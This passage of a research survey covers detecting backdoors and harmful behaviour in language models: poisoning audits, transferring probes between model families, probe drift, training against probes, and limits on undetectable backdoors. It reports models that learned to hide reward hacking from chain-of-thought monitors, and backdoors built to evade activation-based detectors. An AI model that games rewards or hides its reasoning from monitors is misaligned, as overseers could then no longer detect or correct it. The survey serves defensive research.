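Sun and colleagues built their own method, also called Localize-and-Detect, to find this kind of attack without knowing the task or the planted content. It compares the fine-tuned model with its base model and uses only their outputs. The auditor prepares up to 30 prompts for each of 141 tasks. The first stage looks for the tasks on which the two models differ most:

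1. Have the base model continue each prompt for up to 64 tokens.
2. Give both models this text and record the probabilities they assign to each next token.
3. Measure how far the probabilities differ, average the result over each task, and keep the three tasks with the highest averages.

If p and q are the two models' probabilities and m is their average, the measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

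JS = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

It is 0 when the models agree completely and 0.69 when they have no likely tokens in common. If one model gives two words probabilities of 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, it is 0.10.

Since harmless fine-tuning can also cause large differences, the second stage examines what the models write:

1. Sample up to 90 responses from each model on each of the three tasks.
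2. Find phrases of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's responses and never appear in the base model's.
3. Ignore phrases that merely repeat words from the prompt.
4. Flag the model if any remaining phrase appears in at least 60% of its responses to a task.

The main tests used 216 poisoned models, half made from Llama and half from Qwen. Poisoned examples made up 1% to 5% of the training data. An audit counted as correct only if it named the right task.

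| Result | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned models | 108 | 108 |
| Right task among the three selected | 73 | 81 |
| Planted content detected when given the right task | 64 | 68 |
| Poisoned and right task named by the full method | 56 | 61 |
| Clean models flagged | 0 of 8 | 1 of 9 |

The full method therefore succeeded on 117 of the 216 models, or 54%. Many of the attacks it missed barely worked. Among the Llama models, it succeeded on 45 of the 53 that produced the planted content in at least 60% of responses, but on only 11 of the other 55. The method's 60% threshold partly explains this pattern. The method would usually miss a backdoor that activates only occasionally, even though such a backdoor could do serious damage.

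Comparing models with their base model kept false alarms low. In the wider tests, the method flagged one of 30 clean models. When the researchers gave the second stage the right task but did not exclude phrases that the base model used, it detected 107 of the 108 poisoned Llama models but also flagged 28 of the 30 clean ones. Many tasks have stock phrases, and the base model's responses show which ones are normal. The remaining false alarm came from "make sure", a phrase that ordinary fine-tuning had taught one model to use in dialogue summaries.

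Narrowing the search to three tasks was just as important. When the second stage tested all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models and named the right task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned ones. With so many tasks, at least one was likely to contain a harmless new phrase.

The method also depends on the attacked task being on the auditor's list. When Sun and colleagues removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. For the other eight, it identified the wrong task but found at least part of the planted content or an example of the planted category, because the attack had also affected other tasks. The method therefore needs a list of tasks to check, much as a signature library needs a list of concepts, even though it doesn't need a description of the danger.

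An audit can still fail when its list includes the right task. When the researchers retrained 12 of the models with harmless examples from 100 tasks instead of 20, the number of correct audits fell from eight to one, because ordinary training tasks took most of the top three places. Keeping the top ten tasks instead of three restored the number to eight. But with the original 20 training tasks, keeping ten lowered it from eight to six and caused a false alarm on one of three clean models. An auditor who doesn't know how many tasks were used in training can't tell how many to keep.

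Access to activations did not help much. Comparing the two models' activations put the right task in the top three for 25 to 29 of the 108 Llama models, depending on which activations the researchers used, while comparing outputs did so for 73. When the researchers also compared the activations with those of clean fine-tuned models, they found the right task every time. But in three matched pairs, this method also ranked the task first for a clean model trained on the same task, so it had detected the fine-tuning rather than the poisoning.

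### Planted backdoors and dangers from ordinary training

Planted backdoors let researchers count what a detector misses, which is almost impossible for dangers that nobody has found. But planting a backdoor can also create the regularities that a detector uses. Microsoft's scanner, for example, relied on models memorising poisoned examples. A harmful habit that emerges gradually from ordinary training may not come from such examples, and it may also lack a fixed output or a sharp boundary between inputs that activate it and inputs that don't.

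TrojAI did find some dangers that arose naturally. Models sometimes learned false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger. Trigger inversion may therefore flag a model that nobody has tampered with. This would count as a false alarm in a contest, but a developer might want to fix the flaw. Reese and colleagues conclude that some of the programme's methods could help find and repair such flaws.

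A model that behaves well until it has a chance to betray its users would be harder to find, because the trigger would be a situation rather than a pattern or phrase. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to recover such triggers, for example the belief that the year is 2028. The researchers searched for a vector that would produce the planted behaviour when added to the model's activations, then compared it with sparse autoencoder features to see what it represented. The methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

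## Whether a detector carries over to another model family

A signature library is much more useful if its detectors also work on later models. AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new model has its own activation space. A developer who had to rebuild 50 detectors for every release might decide to maintain far fewer.

Three things might carry over to a new model:

- the detector, if the developer can translate its direction into the new activation space without new examples of the danger
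- the recipe and data, which the developer can use to fit a new direction, as Anthropic did for each of its sleeper agents
- the knowledge that a mechanism exists, which tells the developer what to look for but leaves the work of collecting examples

Reusing the recipe takes little work when the labels describe the text. A request for help with a cyberattack keeps its label whichever model reads it, so the developer can run the old prompts through the new model and train another probe. The recipe takes more work to reuse when the labels describe the model's behaviour. A false statement that was a lie from the old model may be an honest mistake from the new one, so the developer has to elicit new lies and check them. Translating the detector would save the most work in these cases.

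### Why copying a direction fails

Models often differ in the number of activations per layer. Qwen 2.5 3B has 2,048 in its residual stream and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, so a direction from one has the wrong length for the other. Equal lengths don't solve the problem, because nothing in training makes the 17th activation of one model represent the same thing as the 17th activation of another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and activations per layer, and the copied probes did no better than chance.

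Suppose an old model has two activations, (a₁, a₂), and a new model represents the same information as (10a₂, a₁), with the order swapped and a₂ multiplied by 10. A probe for the old model adds the two activations, so an input with activations (3, 2) scores 5. The same input has activations (20, 3) in the new model, and the copied probe gives it 23, a score that depends mostly on a₂. The right probe for the new model has weights (0.1, 1), which give 0.1 × 20 + 3 = 5.

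### The transfer rule

To find the right probe for real models, a developer can run both models on the same texts and look for a matrix M and an offset b that predict the old model's activations from the new model's. If A is the old model and B the new one,

h_A(x) ≈ M h_B(x) + b

The old probe gives an input the score w · h_A(x). Substituting the approximation gives

w · h_A(x) ≈ w · (M h_B(x) + b) = (Mᵀw) · h_B(x) + w · b

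So the probe for the new model is Mᵀw. Because the last term, w · b, is the same for every input, it affects where the threshold should be but not which inputs score highest.

Steering directions convert differently from probes. To steer a model, researchers add a vector to its activations, as Anthropic did with its emotion vectors. If the matrix N predicts the new model's activations from the old model's, then adding δ to the old activations corresponds to adding Nδ to the new ones, and the offset cancels. In the example, the first activation is ten times larger in the new model, so adding (1, 1) in the old model corresponds to adding (10, 1) in the new one. The probe (1, 1) instead became (0.1, 1), because a tenth of the weight on the larger activation gives the same contribution to the probe's output.

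Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both rules on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted each matrix on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia, which had no labels for the concepts they wanted to detect. They used ridge regression, which minimises

Σ ‖h_A(x) − M h_B(x) − b‖² + α‖M‖²

The second term discourages large entries in M, and the researchers used another 3,200 texts to choose its strength, α. They fitted M and N separately because a matrix between spaces of different dimensions has no inverse.

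They then moved probes for true answers and for positive reviews between the models in every direction, for twelve tests in total. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of probes built for the target model. The target models' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, so the transferred ones scored roughly 0.87 to 0.94. When the researchers moved probes into Gemma using the rule for steering vectors, the probes kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC. Steering vectors moved by the correct rule had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target model's own vectors.

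If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a fall in AUROC from 0.96 to 0.89 halves the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate, from 56% to 28%. The matrices also explained less of the variance in activations on the test material (13% to 47% on the reviews and the true and false answers) than on new neutral texts (48% to 70%). A developer who checked the fit only on neutral text would have overestimated how well the matrices fitted the test material.

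Truth and sentiment are properties of the text the model reads. A third probe came closer to measuring the model's own state, because it predicted whether the model would fail to answer a question correctly in six attempts. It kept 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC. All these results come from three models, so the tests are not fully independent.

### Describing an input by its distance from shared examples

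Another approach avoids fitting a matrix. The developer chooses a few hundred texts, called anchors, and runs both models on them. For each new input, the developer measures the angle between its activation vector and that of every anchor,

angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

and trains the probe on this list of angles. If an input is close to an anchor about explosives and far from one about gardening in the old model, the same should be roughly true in the new one. Rotating the activation space or reordering its coordinates leaves the angles unchanged, although stretching it in some directions doesn't.

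Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so they didn't have to match one model's layers to another's. They tested three kinds of probe. The first predicted the correct answer to a multiple-choice question before the model had answered. The second recognised unsafe replies to prompts from two datasets, with labels from a separate safety model. The third predicted whether a solution to a maths problem would reach the right answer, based on its first 128 tokens.

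The table shows AUROCs. For the original models, it compares probes trained on each model with probes transferred from another model. The last three columns show transfer to models that were not used to choose the probes.

| Task | Own probe | Transferred | To OLMo 3 7B | To Gemma 3 12B | To GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a question | 0.937 | 0.896 | 0.902 | 0.936 | 0.944 |
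| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.630 | 0.575 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 | 0.876 | 0.726 | 0.669 |
| Correct maths solution | 0.818 | 0.780 | not in this test | not in this test | 0.524 |

Transfer worked well for quiz answers and unevenly for safety. The BeaverTails figures for the three newer models are imprecise, because at most 4.8% of their replies were unsafe. The maths result for GPT-OSS is clearer. The transferred probe was almost at chance, although a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so the information was present in the model's activations. GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of the network. Bakker and Louizos suspect that this contributed to the failure but couldn't separate its effect from that of other differences.

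Transfer lowered the catch rate at a 10% false-positive rate more than it lowered the AUROC. Transfer was also less reliable when the source of the prompts changed along with the model. A probe for unsafe replies had an AUROC of 0.651 when it was moved from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and to a new model at once. A probe can fail in a new situation even within one model, as Yoo and Skapars found with sandbagging.

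*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) used 300 anchors to compare ten concepts, including refusal, toxicity and sycophancy, in five model families. Kim and Han held out each family in turn and trained classifiers on the others. For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, the average AUROC was 0.95, and a classifier choosing among all ten concepts was right 83% of the time.

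Some of these scores may reflect the choice of examples. For toxicity, the positive examples were online comments and the negative ones were news stories, so a classifier could have succeeded by recognising news. The positive and negative examples came from different datasets for three of the four concepts with an average AUROC of 1.00. The classifier that distinguished anger from joy, using examples from a single dataset, scored 0.77. The refusal examples were harmful and harmless requests, so that classifier recognised the type of request rather than the model's decision to refuse.

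Gemma 2 was the exception. For seven of the ten concepts, the ten-way classifier recognised at most 7% of the examples from Gemma 2. It recognised none for toxicity, although a separate classifier still ranked toxic text above harmless text with an AUROC of 0.93. A detector can therefore still rank examples well in a new model when its decisions are useless. Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma 3 with a fitted matrix and did not have this problem. This may be because a matrix can correct for differences of scale that distort angles, but the two studies also used different versions of Gemma.

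### A deception probe across three families

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tried the anchor approach on deception in three small models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once after being told to play a role in a story where the fact was false. Nyoma described the activations by their similarity to 48 anchors, trained a probe on one model and tested it on another. AUROC ranged from 0.87 to 0.98 across the six possible transfers, with an average of 0.933.

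The instructions to lie made the lying prompts longer than the honest ones, so the probe could have been detecting length. Nyoma repeated the test with filler added to the honest prompts. The probe still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfers involving Phi-3 failed or reversed. The AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe nearly always ranked honest answers above lies. The filler changed Phi-3's activations unusually strongly, so the test can't show whether the original result depended on prompt length.

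Nyoma also trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game in another model family, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.821, so the probes weren't relying only on the wording of one instruction. But the models were told to deceive in both settings. Cooney and colleagues found that, within single models, probes for instructed lies do much worse on lies that a model learned to tell in training.

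### From small models to large ones

Developers usually release models in several sizes, and building detectors on the smallest would take the least compute. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why those detectors might also work on the larger models. Models trained on similar data with the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) may learn a shared set of features. Each model's activations would then be a linear projection of those features, so a linear map should convert one model's activations into another's. The argument requires both models to use the same features to the same degree, which is least likely for abilities that only the larger model has.

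Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted maps in both directions between models of the same family. A probe transferred from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million worked about as well as a probe trained on the larger model. They also transferred whole sparse autoencoders. The directions that detect features transfer in the same way as probes, and those that reconstruct the activations transfer in the same way as steering vectors.

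The transferred autoencoders were much worse than ones trained on the larger model. Moving one from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left up to 42% of the variance in activations unexplained. This is partly because directions from a small model can cover only as many dimensions of the large model's space as the small model has, so a transferred autoencoder would miss anything the large model represents outside those dimensions. Starting from a transferred autoencoder still reduced the computation needed to train a good one for the larger Pythia model by 30% to 50%.

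Bakker and Louizos tested transfer across the largest difference in model size, moving a probe for correct quiz answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to a 70-billion-parameter one. It reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the large model, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained there. A probe trained and tested on the small model reached only 0.682, and one moved from the large model to the small one performed near chance. The small model evidently didn't encode many of the correct answers, so no probe could find them there.

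Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) simplified the fitting further in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* by using the vectors that models assign to output tokens instead of recorded activations. Their maps transferred steering vectors from smaller Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter one. But the token vectors of different-sized Gemma 2 models had much less in common, so the method may not work for every family. *PRISM* (2026) describes a map from a smaller model to a larger sibling, fitted only on harmless inputs.

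A single fixed map may be too simple across model families. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a small network that predicts a map for each input, including which layers correspond. The network reconstructed activations more accurately than fixed maps did across 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and it was particularly effective between models from different families.

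A probe can also use a model's output probabilities instead of its activations. *The Model's Tell* (2026) trained such probes to recognise attempts to extract a model's system prompt, then moved them unchanged between models with 4 to 109 billion parameters. Several transfers within a model family worked well, and many between families kept substantial performance. These probes need no map between activation spaces, but they can detect only what affects the output probabilities.

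### From one backdoor to another

A detector may also need to carry over from one instance of a mechanism to another in the same model. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. For each trigger t, they measured the average change it caused in the activations of a layer:

c(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)]

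In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity of these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two random words. It was still 0.6 to 0.8 for two triggers of different kinds, such as a random word and a Shakespearean style.

Backdoors with the same purpose might therefore share internal machinery, and the researchers used this to remove backdoors whose triggers the defender doesn't know:

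1. Fine-tune the suspect model to comply with harmful requests that contain a known trigger, "BadMagic". This plants a dummy backdoor.
2. Fine-tune it again to refuse harmful requests that contain the same trigger.

The second step removes the dummy and, if the dummy and the unknown backdoor share machinery, disables the unknown backdoor too. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests that contained the unknown trigger.

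| Unknown trigger | No defence | Ordinary training on refusals | Dummy backdoor planted and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

The second step also teaches the model to refuse, but the comparison with ordinary refusal training indicates that this alone doesn't explain the result. The method lowered the attacks' success rate to between 0% and 7% on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and to at most about 3% on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion. The researchers planted the dummy in the larger models during the same training that planted the unknown backdoor. Treating a finished model took less than nine minutes on one graphics card for the smaller models.

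The defender has to know what the unknown backdoor makes the model do. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult the user and the unknown one made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 62% on Llama and from 83% to 48% on Qwen, and did not help on Mistral. The researchers did not test attackers who design a backdoor to cause different changes in the activations. Each result comes from a single run, with 99 test prompts in the main experiments.

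Iwahana and colleagues removed backdoors rather than detecting them, but their similarity measurements suggest a way to build a signature. A developer could plant a dummy backdoor in a copy of each new model, train a probe on its effects, and use the probe to look for unknown backdoors with the same purpose. The developer would repeat this method for each model instead of adapting an old detector. Nobody has yet shown how many such backdoors the probe would catch at a tolerable false-positive rate.

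### What a new model would require

The evidence for translating a probe is strongest for properties of text, such as truth, sentiment and topic, in ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. Within a single family, there is also evidence for probes on quiz answers in models with up to 70 billion parameters. For deception, the only evidence comes from models with fewer than 4 billion parameters that were instructed to lie. None of these experiments transferred a detector for dangerous behaviour that had arisen naturally, or tested transfer to a frontier model.

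Even a well-translated detector needs new harmless data to reset its threshold, because errors in the map can shift all the scores. The developer can collect this data easily. Measuring the catch rate requires examples of the danger in the new model, and without them nobody can tell a successful transfer from a failed one like the maths probe on GPT-OSS. A developer could sensibly use a translated detector as a temporary safeguard and to find the first examples for training a replacement.

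A new architecture also makes the first step harder, because both methods need a vector from each model at a comparable point in the same text. Tokenizers divide text differently, which is one reason to use the vector at the last token of a whole passage. A mixture-of-experts model still has a residual stream, so the developer can apply the methods to it but won't know in advance whether they will work. If a future architecture had no residual stream, the developer would first have to find out which of its internal values carry similar information.

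### What an anomaly detector has to rebuild

An anomaly detector based on activations has no signature to translate, but it describes normal processing in only one model. To use Mahalanobis distance on another model, the developer has to estimate the mean, covariance and threshold again. The old values can be wrong by orders of magnitude. At the layers that Sadeghi and Becker studied, a typical activation vector had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. The variance of an average activation within one class of text was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A change of 1 would therefore be about ten standard deviations in Llama and less than a sixtieth of one in Gemma.

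Running the trusted inputs through the new model and recomputing the mean and covariance is simpler and more accurate than translating the old statistics. In principle, the developer could translate them using the matrix N and offset c that map the old model to the new one. The mean μ would become Nμ + c and the covariance Σ would become NΣNᵀ. But a map that explains 70% of the variance leaves out the other 30%, so ordinary variation in the missing directions would look anomalous.

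Those inputs can carry over, but the developer has to decide again whether the new model handles them normally. The developer also has to repeat the tests with planted anomalies, because even a correctly rebuilt detector may work less well on the new model. In EleutherAI's tests, Mahalanobis distance worked less well on Llama than on Mistral.

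## What changes when models or attackers adapt to the detector

Further training can stop a detector from working because it changes the activations the detector reads. Ordinary fine-tuning can do this unintentionally. Training that rewards low detector scores can do it more selectively, by making dangerous cases look harmless to the detector. An attacker can also build a model to look normal from the start. In all three cases the detector raises few alarms, but the remedies differ.

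### Ordinary training

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. Some updates quantized the weights, storing them with fewer bits to save memory. The others were LoRA fine-tunes on general instructions, safety or privacy. With several layers and several versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 comparisons, many of them closely related.

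Quantization did little harm to the probes. It lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases, and no probe fell below 0.70, the minimum Duan considered useful. LoRA fine-tuning lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and in 54% when Duan applied it to a quantized model. About one probe in seven was below 0.70 after either kind of fine-tuning.

The damage also depended on what the probe detected. The table covers all twelve updates together.

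| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 | Median change in catch rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | 57% | 28% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 4% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 4% | −11.7 points |
| Unsafe requests among safe lookalikes | 0.993 | 8% | 0% | −3.3 points |

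The probe for high-stakes situations looks fairly robust by AUROC, with a median fall of only 0.014, but its catch rate at a strict threshold fell the most. A developer who tracked only AUROC after each update would probably miss that drop.

The probes failed because the signal, though still present, had moved. In 42 cases, Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and it recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. The fine-tuning did not reward the model for evading the probes, so this is drift rather than evasion.

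Longer training can cause more drift. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the accuracy of probes fitted to a model partway through training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. The paper also describes a worse failure, in which training made activations more similar to a probe's reconstruction of them and so removed whatever the probe couldn't recover. New probes lost accuracy too, which means the information was gone and refitting wouldn't help.

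Thresholds can fail even when a probe still ranks inputs correctly. Suppose scores on harmless inputs are normally distributed and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, for a false-positive rate of 1%. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the AUROC stays the same but the false-positive rate rises to about 9%. If the update instead lowers every score by the same amount, there are almost no false alarms, but the detector catches fewer harmful inputs, with no visible sign of the problem.

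*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) tests frozen probes by running the same prompts through models before and after an update. A loss of accuracy and a large change in the false-positive rate don't always occur together. When Das and Fioretto moved probes from Qwen 2.5 7B to its chat version, the probes lost accuracy at most layers. But in the 2026 paper, the false-positive rate at the old threshold stayed within a factor of two for the same change of model.

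### A detector in the reward

Putting a detector in the training objective trains the model to score well on it, and the developer hopes the model will do so by behaving better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests when this happens. They used two models that complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed, and one that often lied under pressure, Qwen3 14B.

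At each step, the model wrote some responses, and probes scored the activations for each token. If zₖ is the score from probe k, with positive scores meaning harmful or dishonest, training minimised

L = average over tokens of Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ) + β × (drift from the original model)

A token that scores 0.5 adds a penalty of 1.5, and one that scores −1 or lower adds nothing. The last term, weighted by β, penalises changes from the original model's output probabilities on harmless prompts.

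With frozen probes, the probe penalty fell to zero, but the models still gave harmful answers, and every model scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Harmfulness fell substantially when the probes were updated after each training step. In the honesty experiment, the share of test prompts on which Qwen stayed consistent with its own stated beliefs rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe, and to 75% with a set of linear probes.

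The honesty figures come from 100 prompts and from the best points reached during training, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. Still, the gains are large, and the answers remained coherent. When asked to argue that *Tyrannosaurus rex* was a hoax, the original model did so, while the trained model replied that the claim was false.

Training with a penalty on activations linked to harmfulness had stranger results. The models almost never refused outright. When asked for bomb-making instructions, Llama interpreted "bomb" as a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A large share of the answers, particularly Mistral's, were garbled text. The penalty discouraged certain activations without specifying what a good answer looked like.

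The researchers also checked whether new detectors would still work after the training. They fitted new linear probes to the trained models, and these reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, close to the values for the original models. New probes could also still detect harmfulness after training against frozen probes. But the main test used held-out examples from the same labelled datasets as before. It shows that the models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless text, but doesn't establish that a probe would catch whatever bad behaviour remained after training.

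Other experiments have had mixed results. Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that preference learning with lie detectors can induce either honesty or evasion. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study from the research organisation FAR.AI, used a deception probe as a penalty to reduce reward hacking. According to the Zurich and Tübingen researchers, these two studies indicate that the outcome depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm, and how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point.

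A lie detector's quality matters because any irrelevant cue it responds to gives the model a way to lower its score without becoming more honest. Cundy and Gleave examined one example by hand and found that their detector responded mainly to whether an answer was true, but partly to irrelevant cues.

People disagree about whether developers should train on internal signals. Zvi Mowshowitz has called it "the most forbidden technique", because a model trained this way may learn to defeat the tools that auditors depend on. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, has argued that it is reasonable to study. The new results are evidence that such training does not always ruin detection, but they come from models with at most 14 billion parameters and fairly light training, and the researchers leave open what stronger optimisation would do.

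### An accidental penalty at Google

A detector can become part of the training reward by mistake. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Monitors often check this reasoning for signs of cheating, so the penalty discouraged the model from writing those signs down.

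According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61% over the run, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end. The model mentioned 89 of the original 100 and left out 11, but by the end it mentioned 80 and left out 46. Hacks that a reader of the reasoning could easily catch fell by only about a tenth, while hacks that such a reader would miss roughly quadrupled. Anyone who tracked only the wording would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

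Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. The wording stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change in the other one. Without such a comparison, a developer can't easily tell whether a model's wording changed to evade the detector or just drifted.

OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* reported that adding a monitor of the model's written reasoning to the reward could make agents more capable and better aligned, but limited this finding to light optimisation. A developer therefore can't assume that a penalty that helps early in training will keep helping.

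### An attacker who designs against a detector

An attacker has more freedom than a training process because the attacker can choose which detector to defeat and keep trying until that detector fails. Keenan and colleagues tested this case with a backdoor in Gemma 2 2B, trained with a penalty on visible differences between activations on triggered and ordinary inputs. The table compares this backdoor with another of theirs that used a simple tag and no concealment.

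| Detector | AUROC, simple backdoor | AUROC, concealed backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis distance, normalised | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED (topological features of activations) | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder reconstruction error | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All four activation-based detectors did worse on the concealed backdoor, though by very different amounts. The autoencoder scored below chance, so it tended to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than attacks. Functional attribution, which compares how answers depend on the weights, was unaffected.

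This is good evidence that a backdoor built to evade activation-based detectors doesn't automatically evade functional attribution. It is much weaker evidence that functional attribution is robust, because the test covered only one concealed backdoor in one small model, and the attacker was not trying to defeat functional attribution. Mahalanobis distance also looked strong until somebody designed a backdoor against it. A fair test of robustness would give attackers full knowledge of functional attribution and time to adapt, much as virus writers could test their programs against current scanners before releasing them.

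### What theory rules out

A skilled enough attacker may be able to defeat every practical audit of a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can find. In some cases this holds even when the tester has full access to the weights and training data.

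That result concerns audits of a whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied how much it helps a detector to receive the trigger. Their work for the Alignment Research Center analyses a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from that source selects the trigger, x*.
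3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with the trigger, with equal probability, and has to say which.

The defender can see the whole function and sample its answers on ordinary inputs. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance.

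The random trigger in step 2 is essential. Suppose each allowed function answers yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose an original function that answers yes on the trigger and a backdoored one that answers yes on some other random input. With either function, the defender would almost always see an input unrelated to the function, on which it answers no, so the defender could only guess which function it had.

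With a random trigger, the defender's chances depend on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the allowed functions can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For example, functions that output yes for numbers above some cutoff and no for the rest have a VC dimension of 1. Depending on the cutoff, they can output yes or no for a single number, but no cutoff gives yes for the smaller of two numbers and no for the larger.

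If d is the VC dimension, the main theorem states that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender does well if dε is tiny and may be reduced to guessing if it isn't.

The winning strategy is a simple anomaly detector. The defender samples the function's answers on ordinary inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the suspect input. If the real answer differs from the prediction, the input may be a trigger. The samples might include another input on which f* is wrong, which could make the prediction wrong, so the defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote.

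Suppose d is 100 and ε is one in a million. With about 250,000 samples per vote, the prediction method is wrong on at most 0.04% of inputs on average, and the chance that a vote includes a spoiled sample is at most 25%. Because each vote uses new samples, taking the majority of many votes almost eliminates the error from spoiled samples, and the defender's total chance of losing is well below 1%.

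Rarer backdoors are harder to find for an auditor who doesn't have the trigger, but they are easier to catch this way because they corrupt fewer samples. However, the VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with the number of weights, so for a model with billions of weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion. The defender would also need an impractical number of samples.

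Limits on computing power make defence harder. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from random examples. An efficient defence also exists for some functions that are hard to learn. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, a class that includes most practical computations. The attacker can scramble such a circuit so thoroughly that reading it does not help the defender.

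Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a more hopeful case. If every input is equally likely, a defender can check an input in the time it takes to run one tree, which is faster than learning the tree from examples. The defence uses the tree's structure, so it is more like examining a mechanism than predicting an output.

These theorems don't settle what happens with real language models. The negative results involve deliberate cryptographic disguise, and there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary training to produce it. The positive results assume that the attacker didn't choose the trigger, but someone who plants a backdoor usually chooses it. So a developer can't expect a general guarantee against a skilled attacker, though drift and most training pressure pose a much weaker challenge.

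### Keeping detectors out of training

The simplest defence against training pressure is to leave the detector out of the reward, as Anthropic did with its feature library. This works for both signature and anomaly detectors, but it doesn't protect against drift or an attacker who trains the model elsewhere.

Keeping a detector out of training means giving up a training signal that might have worked. In the Zurich and Tübingen experiments, training with updated probes also made models harder to tamper with. A standard technique for removing refusals raised the harmfulness score of ordinary Llama 3 8B from 0.09 to 0.76, but raised the scores of the probe-trained models by at most 0.07. This is partly because the probe-trained models hardly used refusals in the first place, though a developer may not care why the protection works.

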